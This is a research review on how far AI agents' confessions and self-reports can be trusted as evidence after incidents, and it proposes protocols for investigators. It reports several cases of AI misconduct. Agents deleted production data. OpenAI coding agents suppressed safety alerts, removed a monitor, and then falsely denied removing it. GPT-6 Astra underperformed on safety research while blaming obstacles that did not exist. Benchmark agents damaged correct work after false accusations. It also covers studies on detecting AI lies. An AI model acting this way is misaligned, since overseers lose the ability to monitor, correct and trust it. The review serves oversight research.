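Keeping the vector on during the question didn't help models report pain either. At about the strength used in the original work, they named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials. Models did better with sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 comparisons, a steered model attributed the injected emotion to itself more often than to a neutral passage by someone else, by 2 to 30 points. But the vector was still on, so those models were describing a state they were still in.

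A probe on the activations at the point where the report began could still tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. When Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction. Re-applying the pain direction when the model reported on itself made it less likely to mention pain or any other change. An investigator who asked this model why it had deleted the photographs would probably have received an answer that left out the cause.

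"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. Ferrara asked steered models to complete a sentence beginning "I feel:", and at the original strength 9 out of 10 completions contained words like "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions in that test, under any direction, mentioned physical pain. The answer options didn't include guilt, so a model might have failed to choose "pain" because the label didn't fit. This can't fully explain the failures, because the models also failed to report that anything had changed, and they did no better with this direction when they could describe their state in their own words. The completions also raise the possibility that some of the self-abasement in confessions comes from a state that the model doesn't otherwise report.

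These results conflict less with those of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues than they first appear to. Most of Ferrara's models were smaller, and the main test used the models' chosen answers, which can hide small shifts in probability. When Ferrara looked at the probabilities, joy, calm and topics such as the ocean and music left some trace, mainly in the Qwen models. Pain and sadness still left none beyond what the text revealed. Whether a state affects a later report thus seems to depend on the kind of state, the model and the prompt.

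### Which states are ready to be put into words

Research on Claude models suggests a reason for this unevenness. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, averaged over a thousand texts. The estimate covers the token where the activation occurs and all later tokens, so it includes the kind of effect an earlier activation would need to have on a later confession.

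The lens picks out a small set of representations, mainly in the middle layers, that a model can report and use in its reasoning. Most of what the network computes lies outside this set. A state outside it could influence an act without the model being able to readily report it. Ferrara's pain direction behaves like such a state, though nobody has shown that it is one.

Some of the concepts the lens finds resemble the content of confessions. In safety tests, it found "panic", "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't mention them. In a model that tended to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". So the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" could in principle have described a state that was available for report. But the lens shows what an activation disposes a model to output across many contexts, and the model may still not output it when someone asks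 about a past act. In its basic form, the lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it might detect "panic" but not "I assumed the volume was only used by staging".

### From a concept to a motive

A confession of motive makes more claims than any of these experiments tested. When the PocketOS agent wrote that it had decided to delete the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch, it mentioned a concept (the mismatch), claimed an attitude towards it (deciding to fix it) and implied that the attitude had led to the command. Even if a model could reliably report that the concept had been active when it acted, this would hardly help an investigator. The credential error is already in the log, and the concept would have been active whether it was the agent's motive or just the last thing it had read.

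An injected vector also differs from a natural intention in extent and form, as well as strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added theirs at 22 layers and at every token of the first turn, including any background document. An intention behind a command might be present at only a few tokens, so a model that can detect the injected vector might miss the intention. On the other hand, a natural intention might be easier to detect because it arises from the context and may be in a form that the rest of the network has learned to process, while an injected vector can be unlike anything that occurred in training.

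An investigator therefore can't dismiss a model's statement "I knew it might reach production" by arguing that nothing from its earlier state could have reached its later words. But the possibility of such access is little support for the claim without a measurement on the same model, with a similar question and a similar state. The likelihood ratios in these experiments run from below 1 to about 50, and the states most like a harmful motive gave some of the weakest results. The experiments would best support a report that something unusual was going on when the model acted, which an investigator would already know from the deleted database.

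## Comparing the confession with what an outside reader would say

To test whether a confession shows special access to the agent's earlier state, an investigator can give the same log to another person or model and compare their explanation with the agent's. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it also works on commercial models whose activations only the company can read.

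### People explaining their own behaviour

The design comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain a choice or judgement by naming a plausible cause, based on theories about behaviour they already hold, rather than by consulting any memory of how they reached it. Their explanation is correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but not if the real cause is something few people would think of. An observer with the same theories should give the same explanation, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reasons with the reasons observers guessed.

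One experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, tested people's memory of an earlier state of mind, which many confessions also purport to describe. In studies of this kind, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who have little reason to write it, or who believe they chose to, usually move towards the essay's position. Bem and McConnell measured people's opinions before the essay. Afterwards they asked what people thought now and what they had thought a week earlier, at the first measurement. People in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately, but those in the experimental group, whose opinions had shifted substantially, reported that they had held their new opinion all along.

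A stranger who knew only someone's present opinion would probably have made the same mistake about their earlier one. Similarly, an agent explaining a deletion has the outcome in its context, so it may report a doubt that only makes sense in hindsight.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of those studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. They recommended asking when people have this access instead of whether they have it.

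The comparison with observers also has a logical limit. If a driver says she braked because a child ran into the road, and every onlooker says the same, their agreement leaves open whether she has access to her reason. The test is informative where outsiders would tend to get the reason wrong.

### Models describing their own tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied the comparison to nine evaluations of model behaviour, such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's policy while using its tools, and blackmail. They tested twelve model configurations from six AI companies. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

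For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model did something under a range of conditions. In one, the model answered questions on different academic subjects, and a user then insisted on a different answer. Each subject was a condition, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The researchers also asked the model to predict its rate in each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

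| What the predictor saw | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
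| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself rather than about agents in general made no clear difference, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. The +0.35 for other models probably overstates their advantage, because averaging several answers cancels some of their random errors. A fairer comparison scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

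A model that writes a confession can usually read a record of its own conduct, and Blandfort and Pawar tested something close to this in a side experiment. They gave six models each other's measured records as well as their own, and asked them to predict the rest of the behaviour. The models predicted no better from their own record (+0.24) than from another model's (+0.25). This suggests that an agent doesn't read a log better merely because the log is its own.

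A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is weak evidence against self-knowledge when models behave much alike. On knowledge questions, models find the same subjects hard, and only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation was specific to a model. On one of the policy evaluations, about 97 per cent was, so self-knowledge could have improved predictions much more. Even there, models that saw the test items reached only +0.11. But that evaluation had just seven scored conditions, and the models saw only the start of what became a long interaction.

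On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after they had seen the results, so it is less secure than the planned comparisons. The wording of the answers suggests a reason for the difference. A model asked "would you" tended to state a policy ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly zero, but the same model estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

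All of these are predictions made in conversations where the model hadn't yet acted, so they can't show whether a model can report a trace that an act left in its cached state. They also concern rates over many situations, whereas a confession usually concerns one event. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation inside a model represents such a rate, while a doubt about one deletion could well be present in the activations.

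The results apply better to the parts of a confession that describe a standing tendency, such as a statement that the agent often acts before checking. A promise to verify next time is a prediction about the agent's own behaviour, which is what the study tested. Models' predictions were nearly worthless when they had only a description to go on. The 15-point bias may not apply to confessions, because Blandfort and Pawar measured it without an accusation, and an accusation could push a model the other way.

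### Where models beat outsiders

Two other studies found that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict whether their answer to a prompt would be an even number, what its second character would be, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without reasoning first. The researchers then gave each model the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

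Before training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To test an outsider's predictions, they trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions remained accurate.

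Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a property of its own answer by self-simulation, which means computing the answer internally and then identifying the property. That would explain why their models did poorly at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories. Training the models to make these predictions also didn't improve their performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

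Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without any such training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks, again with no reasoning allowed before the prediction. A model has to:

- predict a particular word of its own answer;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning at length;
- identify which of several similar prompts led it to write a given text;
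- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can guess.

The researchers first checked that different models gave different answers to the underlying questions, so that there was something distinctive to know about each model. Models then scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them (p = 0.021). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

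That result pools four different tasks. In the clue game, every model scored above 90 per cent, which leaves little room for differences. Identifying the prompt is the task most like a confession, because it requires working backwards from an output to its cause. Scores on that task ran from 36 to 61 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent with the three candidates offered by the prompt printed in the appendix. The main text, however, describes five candidates.

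On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2 came closer to its eventual choice when asked to predict where its reasoning would lead than when asked for an immediate answer. But the request for a prediction may simply have made the model weigh the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues conjecture something similar, based on their finding that the request spread attention over more of the text in another model, Qwen3-32B. An outside model given the same request might improve as much.

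The result can also depend on which outsider is chosen. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. In these areas, researchers can directly measure a model's knowledge from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Song and Mahowald asked whether a model's stated judgements predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a second model with nearly identical knowledge. The judgements did not, so by this measure the models failed to introspect.

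Binder and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-4o, a quite different model. GPT-4o may have done worse because it would have answered the original question differently, and training on a limited number of examples may not fully correct for this. Some of Llama's 17-point advantage may therefore come from the difference between the two models. We don't know whether a near-copy of Llama would have done as well as Llama did.

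The positive results cover short answers that a model can compute in one go, and the clearest required special training. A confession about a single command somewhat resembles those tasks, but self-simulation could support only a statement about tendencies, such as "I was likely to delete the volume", and not one about a passing doubt in a single run.

### Explanations after an error

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), models explained their choices after making them. Lee gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and the 45-year-old's was mostly about ice hockey, so anyone relying on stereotypes would tend to get them wrong. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led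 to its choices.

| Model | Correct matches with no extra context | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

Random matching would be right 33 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, stating an average confidence of 88 per cent, yet it diagnosed itself most readily. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgement, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as descriptions of the process that produced the answer.

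The first conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotyping more often. The count is also crude, since it includes any word beginning with "stereotyp", even in sessions where the model had matched everyone correctly.

The second conclusion may be right, but the counts don't establish it, because a model can match answers to people badly and still explain its mistakes correctly. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, so "I relied on a stereotype" may well have been true. But anyone who saw the three answers, the wrong matches and the true ages could have given the same explanation. Lee didn't test whether human readers or outside models would.

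Another of Lee's results would have made a better test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent when the prompt said the answers came from a community-college biology final. The experimenter knows this label caused errors, but an outsider might easily overlook it, as in Nisbett and Wilson's cases of real but implausible causes. If Claude blamed the label more often than outside readers of the same sessions did, that would count in favour of its self-reports, but Lee's word counts don't cover this.

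### A protocol with outside readers

An investigator can run the comparison on a set of test incidents, using the agent that confessed and several outside models.

1. Choose incidents that allow more than one explanation. If the log makes a motive obvious, everyone will name it and the comparison can't reveal anything.

2. Give every reader the same text, including the accusation and the question. Leave out incidents where the agent can read a hidden reasoning trace that the others can't.

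3. Use at least four outside models. Include some from other companies and the closest relative of the agent's model, for the reason that Song and Mahowald's design makes clear. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, models that had to predict another model's performance gave answers that fitted their own performance better, so a single outsider may mostly describe itself. If possible, add a person who knows the software.

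4. Keep the wording of the question the same. An outside model can answer as if the earlier commands were its own. If the agent has to explain "your" act while the others explain "the agent's" act, the pronoun alone may change the answers.

5. Collect several answers per incident from each reader, and the same number from all of them.

6. Have someone split the answers into separate claims about the agent's inner state, such as what it knew or what influenced it. This person should rewrite them in neutral words and shuffle them. Classifiers can often tell which model wrote a text, and a human scorer may learn to recognize a style too.

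7. Decide how to check each kind of claim before anyone sees the results. The scorers, who don't know which reader made a claim, then mark it as true, false or impossible to check, using evidence that was not in the shared text.

8. Count the claims that only the agent made and that proved true, along with those that proved false. Do the same for each outside model, treating it as if it were the one confessing.

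A model that offers many unusual details will get some right by luck, which can make it look insightful. The last step guards against this by checking whether the model's details are right more often than those offered by outside models.

Suppose a team runs an agent without a reasoning trace in a sandbox and collects 30 incidents in which it deleted something it should have kept. The team asks the agent and four outside models what influenced each deletion. One claim might be that the word "temp" in a volume's name made the agent treat the volume as disposable. The team tests this by renaming the volume and rerunning the task to see whether the agent deletes it less often.

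| Invented results | The agent | Average outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about what influenced the deletion | 120 | 110 |
| Claims that another reader also made | 96 | 88 |
| Claims that no other reader made | 24 | 22 |
| Claims that no other reader made and the team could check | 20 | 20 |
| Claims that no other reader made and that proved true | 6 | 5 |

The agent was right about 6 of its 20 checkable claims, or 30 per cent, against 25 per cent for the average outside model. If its true rate were also 25 per cent, it would get 6 or more right about 38 per cent of the time, so this is no sign of special access. If it had got 14 right, luck would be a poor explanation, because the probability of getting 14 or more right would be about 3 in 100,000. These probabilities assume that the claims are independent, but claims about the same incident are often right or wrong together, so the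 team should also check that the correct claims are spread over many incidents.

Suppose the team also checked the 96 claims that both the agent and other readers made, and found that 72 were true. The agent would then have been right about 78 of 116 claims, or about two-thirds. Its confessions would be fairly accurate, but an engineer who had the log and another good model would learn almost nothing new from them.

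Even if the agent does better than the outside readers, self-simulation could be the reason. To check for this, the team can give a fresh copy of the agent the log up to just before the deletion and ask what the agent is likely to do next and why. If the answers contain the same correct details, the agent can predict its own tendencies but hasn't shown that it remembers the event. The fresh copy shouldn't count as an outside reader, because it has the same weights and can repeat much of the original computation.

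An investigator can't calculate rates from a single real incident, such as the one at PocketOS, but can still ask a few outside models to explain the log. If they give the same motive as the agent, the investigator should judge the motive by the log and give the agent's version no extra weight. A detail that only the agent mentions is worth following up because it may point to a file or tool result that nobody else thought to examine, but it deserves little trust until someone checks it. In the invented example, 14 of the 20 details that only the agent mentioned were false.

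## How often models admit what they did not do, or deny what they did

A model questioned about its conduct may admit something it didn't do or deny something it did. How strong an admission is as evidence depends on how often each error happens. This strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of real faults the model admits divided by the share of invented faults it admits. Researchers have measured both shares, but rarely on the same model with the same question.

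### Admissions of invented faults

Janelle Shane gives a more plausible example than the giraffe on AI Weirdness. She falsely told ChatGPT that it had advised her to plant her radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT apologized, said it had given her generic timing better suited to crops such as tomatoes or beans, and promised more careful advice on radishes. A gardener would probably believe this, since a chatbot could easily make that mistake. The giraffe example is easier to dismiss because a chatbot might treat such an accusation as a joke and play along.

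When Shane accused ChatGPT of releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park, ChatGPT admitted it and described what it was doing about them, including using a fleet of robotic ducks to lead them out. A model can invent a remedy along with an admission, so if an agent writes "I deleted the volume and have restored the backup", an investigator should check both the deletion and the restoration.

Shane argues that all of ChatGPT's apologies are fictions of this sort, but her examples can't show that. The model had no record to check her accusations against, and she wasn't trying to measure a rate. The radish case does show that the model can give a specific, sensible reason for something it never did.

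Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested agents that did have a record. In each of the 365 tasks in their benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, the agent completes some work correctly, or takes over correct work from an earlier session, and then receives a message blaming that work for a later failure. The files contain the reasons for the work, but the evidence that would refute the accusation is in an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a correct certificate setting for a website fault. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognized that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

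Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read each run and decided whether the agent had made a false confession, defined as at least partly accepting the blame. Its labels matched those of human experts in 85 per cent of the runs the experts audited. Of the 14 models tested, Qwen-3.5-9B accepted blame most often, while MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then make the damaging change, while stronger ones often made the change after finding the evidence that the work was correct.

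These results matter even for an agent that admits nothing, because people tend to read a repair as a sign of guilt. An agent that reverts its work after an accusation may be doing so only because someone accused it.

The tasks with work from an earlier session come close to testing whether a model will take the blame for another system's output. Agents damaged this inherited work less often than work they had just finished, but this may be because the inherited work came with saved evidence supporting it.

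In a smaller test for *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked three models about four traits, such as making up citations and promoting themselves. Other researchers train traits like these into models to see whether auditors can find them, but none of these three had been trained that way. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to a trait in 31 of 160 answers (19 per cent), Qwen3.5-27B in one and Qwen3.6-27B in four. Some of Llama's 31 confessions may have been true, because a model without this training can still occasionally make up a citation.

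A model's false-admission rate limits how strong the evidence from its admissions can be. Even if Llama confessed every time it had one of these traits, the likelihood ratio for a confession would be 160/31, or about 5. For Qwen3.6-27B the limit would be 40. These limits are rough, since a model that makes no false admissions in 40 questions could still have an underlying rate of about 7 per cent.

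Mild doubt can be enough to make a model back down. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes a case in which Google's Bard retracted an answer after a user gave a reason to doubt it, and ended up with a wrong one. According to *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), asking "Are you sure?" often makes models change their answers. A user who agreed with the answer would be unlikely to ask, so the question suggests a mistake, and a model that can't refute the suggestion may accept it.

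A model can reasonably infer from an accusation that it did something wrong, since people mostly complain when something has gone wrong. But an admission based on that inference only repeats the accuser's suspicion, so an investigator who treats it as confirmation counts the suspicion twice.

### Denials of real faults

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, studied false denials. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie in reply to questions it normally answered correctly. They then asked it 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" and "Are you lying?", each in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80 per cent of cases, and more than 90 per cent when the prompt had it reason privately before answering.

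If a model denies 80 per cent of its real faults and never admits to an invented one, its denial is almost useless as evidence. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, so an investigator who had put the chance of a fault at 30 per cent would lower it only to about 26 per cent.

The instruction to lie was still in GPT-3.5's context when it answered the follow-ups, so it may still have been following it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained versions of the older GPT-3 to lie without an instruction. A version trained on single questions and answers stood by 47 per cent of its lies. Another, whose training examples included affirmative replies to follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", stood by all of its lies. This small change in the format of the training examples made a large difference, which is a good reason not to apply one model's denial rate to another. The models are also long out of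 date.

Even when the denials were uninformative, a simple classifier could use the pattern of a model's other answers to detect whether it had just lied. The researchers asked 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie, including nonsense such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's lies, but it also worked on other models and on lies that flattered a user's opinion. The researchers did not test lies that arise as a by-product of reinforcement learning, which are a closer match for today's coding agents.

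*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies false answers that models give without being asked to. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 such questions, then asked each model whether it had made "any factually inaccurate or biased statements" in its last reply. GPT-5.2 judged whether the model had confessed.

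Qwen3-32B's confessions helped distinguish untruthful replies from truthful ones, though the model also confessed after some truthful replies. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones, so its confessions were evidence that a reply was truthful (a likelihood ratio below 1). This is a real example in a language model of the interrogator's fallacy, which Robert Matthews described for human suspects.

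Some of the apparently false confessions may have been accurate, though. The researchers counted a reply as truthful if it contradicted none of the known facts, mentioned more than half of them and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, so a truthful reply could still leave out nearly half the facts. They instructed GPT-5.2 to count an admission of leaving out key facts as a confession, even though the question to the Qwen models didn't mention omissions. A model could therefore correctly admit that its answer was incomplete and still be counted as having confessed falsely.

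The models judged the same replies much better when they didn't have to confess. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. The two questions also differed in wording, so the gap isn't purely a reluctance to confess, but it does show that a model can fail to admit an error it can recognize.

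### A denial in ordinary work

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems it uses to catch AI misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a researcher had asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to collect feedback from a Slack channel without posting anything there. The agent eventually applied this rule to safety alerts as well and ordered a subagent to suppress them. It then told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. That may well have been true, and nobody had asked about the alerts, so a count of false denials would miss this case.

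An agent running GPT-6 Astra was supposed to copy part of a system from a reference version. It gave the job to a subagent, and the resulting change removed the monitor and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The agent reported the work as done without mentioning any of this. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI said the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

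TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) calls the denial a lie. The changed code shows that the denial was false, but it was a lie only if the model represented the truth when it answered. There is some evidence that it did, because both agents had earlier taken a loosely worded instruction as permission to drop the monitor. An investigator would want to know whether that reasoning was still in the context when the model answered. It is also unclear what "enabled" meant to the model, which may have treated the monitor as inactive. In that case the answer would be mistaken or evasive. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and plans to resample the agents from the same point and examine their activations.

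A later OpenAI report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes a different kind of misreporting, in which Astra blamed obstacles in safety research that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning trace contained no obvious decision to underperform. Asking a model only whether it did something won't reveal a false excuse like this.

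These cases show that a current agent can deny an act without being told to lie. They can't show how often this happens, because OpenAI published them for being alarming, and it gives no figure for how often its agents report their mistakes accurately.

### Whether an admission is credible because it is costly

United States evidence law exempts some statements against the speaker's own interest from its ban on hearsay, on the theory that people seldom invent facts that expose them to punishment. That theory gives little reason to trust a model's confession, because a model that confesses doesn't pay a fine or lose a job. ChatGPT's apology for the radishes, for example, had no effect on anything it wrote afterwards.

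The argument is stronger if it relies on a tendency for models to present themselves favourably, rather than on what a model loses by confessing. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this tendency when models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for agents in general. If a model has this tendency, it will seldom admit a fault unless something else leads it to. Having committed the fault is one such influence. An accusation is another, and its influence is just as strong when the fault is invented.

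A simple calculation shows how the two tendencies interact. Suppose that a model agrees with any accusation with probability a, whatever it did. Otherwise it admits real faults at rate t and invented ones at rate f. Then the likelihood ratio of an admission is

(a + (1 − a)t) / (a + (1 − a)f)

Take a self-flattering model that, left to itself, admits 40 per cent of real faults and 2 per cent of invented ones.

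| Chance that the model simply agrees | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Likelihood ratio of a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.61 |

If this model has no tendency to simply agree with its questioner, its admissions are strong evidence, even though it does not admit most of its faults. A 10 per cent chance that it simply agrees removes most of that value. A few false admissions therefore weaken admissions as evidence more than many false denials do.

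A denial is still just as informative, because a model that denies the fault isn't simply agreeing with the accusation. This assumes that the model is equally prone to agree whether or not it committed the fault. If the log gives the model grounds to reject a false accusation, it may agree less often when it is innocent, which would make both admissions and denials more informative.

### Details that come from the questioner

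People also confess to things they didn't do. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, students were warned not to touch the ALT key while typing letters on a computer. The computer crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. None of them had, but 69 per cent signed a confession, 28 per cent later told another person that they had caused the crash, and 9 per cent made up details of how they did it. The students were more likely to confess if a supposed witness claimed to have seen them press the key.

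Juries find false confessions convincing partly because of the details in them. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 40 people who had confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA evidence. Nearly all the confessions were said to contain facts that only the culprit could have known. Since these people were innocent, they most likely learned those facts from the police, who can disclose them while asking about them.

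Casademunt and colleagues reprint a dialogue from the data they used to train models for honesty. In it, a medical chatbot has a system prompt with instructions to play down emergencies. A user describes a partner's crushing chest pain, and the chatbot attributes it to anxiety or muscle tension. When the user asks whether it was being "fully honest" and adds that the symptoms sound like a heart attack, the chatbot admits to "a serious error" and says these are classic signs of a heart attack.

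The chatbot correctly admits that its advice was bad, but it repeats the user's diagnosis and leaves out the cause. It had instructions to minimize the danger, and they were still in its context when it described the result as an error. Someone who read only the chat would learn that the advice was bad but would get a misleading idea of why.

Detectives can guard against leaks by withholding some facts of the crime. This works less well with an agent, because the log in its context already contains the commands, the error messages and usually the damage. An investigator can still avoid supplying the motive, since a "yes" to "Did you delete the volume to fix the credential mismatch?" adds very little information.

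### How to question an agent

The following rules assume that the investigator has saved the session and is working with copies of it.

1. Disconnect the tools from the copy. An accusation can lead an agent to damage correct work, as Mao and colleagues found.

2. Cut the copy just before the first complaint, then ask an open question such as "What influenced the last command?" Don't mention a motive, a broken rule or a suspected state of mind. If the original question was angry, this also removes its effect.

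3. Put each specific accusation in its own copy, and mix in accusations that are certainly false. They should be about as serious and as plausible as the real ones. "You deleted the customer's invoices" is a poor test if the log plainly shows that the invoices are intact.

4. For states of mind, use accusations that can't both be true. Ask in some copies whether the agent knew that production was at risk, and in others whether the possibility never came up. All the copies share the same past, so at least one of the two accusations is false in every copy. If the agent accepts one in 80 per cent of copies and the other in 70 per cent, it is accepting a false accusation at least 70 per cent of the time.

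5. Vary which answer counts as an admission. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked both "Do you stand by your response?" and "Do you think the above is wrong?", so a model that says yes to everything contradicts itself.

6. Show the act to a fresh copy of the model as another system's work and ask for an assessment. If it recognizes a fault that the agent denied, the denial doesn't show that the model is unable to see the problem.

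7. After the open answer, ask which entry in the log supports each admission. Mao and colleagues report that a simple rule about evidence suppressed false confessions in their tests.

8. Repeat every question in separate copies, and record the share of admissions rather than the most striking reply.

These rules show whether an agent is suggestible, but calculating a likelihood ratio still requires incidents where the truth is known. Suppose a team has 100 sandbox runs with a fault and 100 without it. For each run, the team asks one copy an open question and accuses another copy of the fault.

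| Invented results | Admissions when the fault was real | Admissions when it was not | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Likelihood ratio of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 55 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 11 | 0.47 |
| Accusation | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Here, failing to admit the fault counts as a denial. The accusation produces many more admissions than the open question, but each is much weaker evidence of the fault. If the chance of the fault is 30 per cent based on the other evidence, an admission in reply to the open question raises it to about 83 per cent, while an admission under accusation raises it to only 39 per cent.

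Not mentioning the fault in reply to the open question lowers the chance to 17 per cent, while a denial under accusation lowers it further, to about 10. It is therefore worth asking both questions, in separate copies of the model, and giving more weight to an admission in reply to the open question and to a denial under accusation. The team shouldn't multiply the two ratios, though, because answers from the same model about the same run aren't independent.

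The ratio of 11 is also imprecise. Five false admissions in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 11 per cent, so the real ratio could be as low as 5 or higher than 30.

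## Checking the confession against evidence from the time of the act

A team can check the disk to see which sandbox runs included a deletion. It is much harder to tell in which runs the model knew that production was at risk, or whether its statement after a real incident, "I knew it might reach production", is true. The best evidence is the reasoning trace that preceded the command or the activations at the command itself, both of which date from before the accusation. The model's behaviour in other tasks where the same knowledge would matter can also help.

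### What a reasoning trace leaves out

If the agent wrote "this volume may be shared with production, but deleting it is the quickest fix" just before the command, the confession is almost certainly right about the risk, because the agent wrote that sentence before the database was destroyed and before anyone accused it. A trace that doesn't mention production is harder to interpret, because models often leave out things that affected their answers.

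*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such omissions. In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out steps leading to 4, but researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would give 4. In tests with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can make a model's written reasoning look less faithful than it is.

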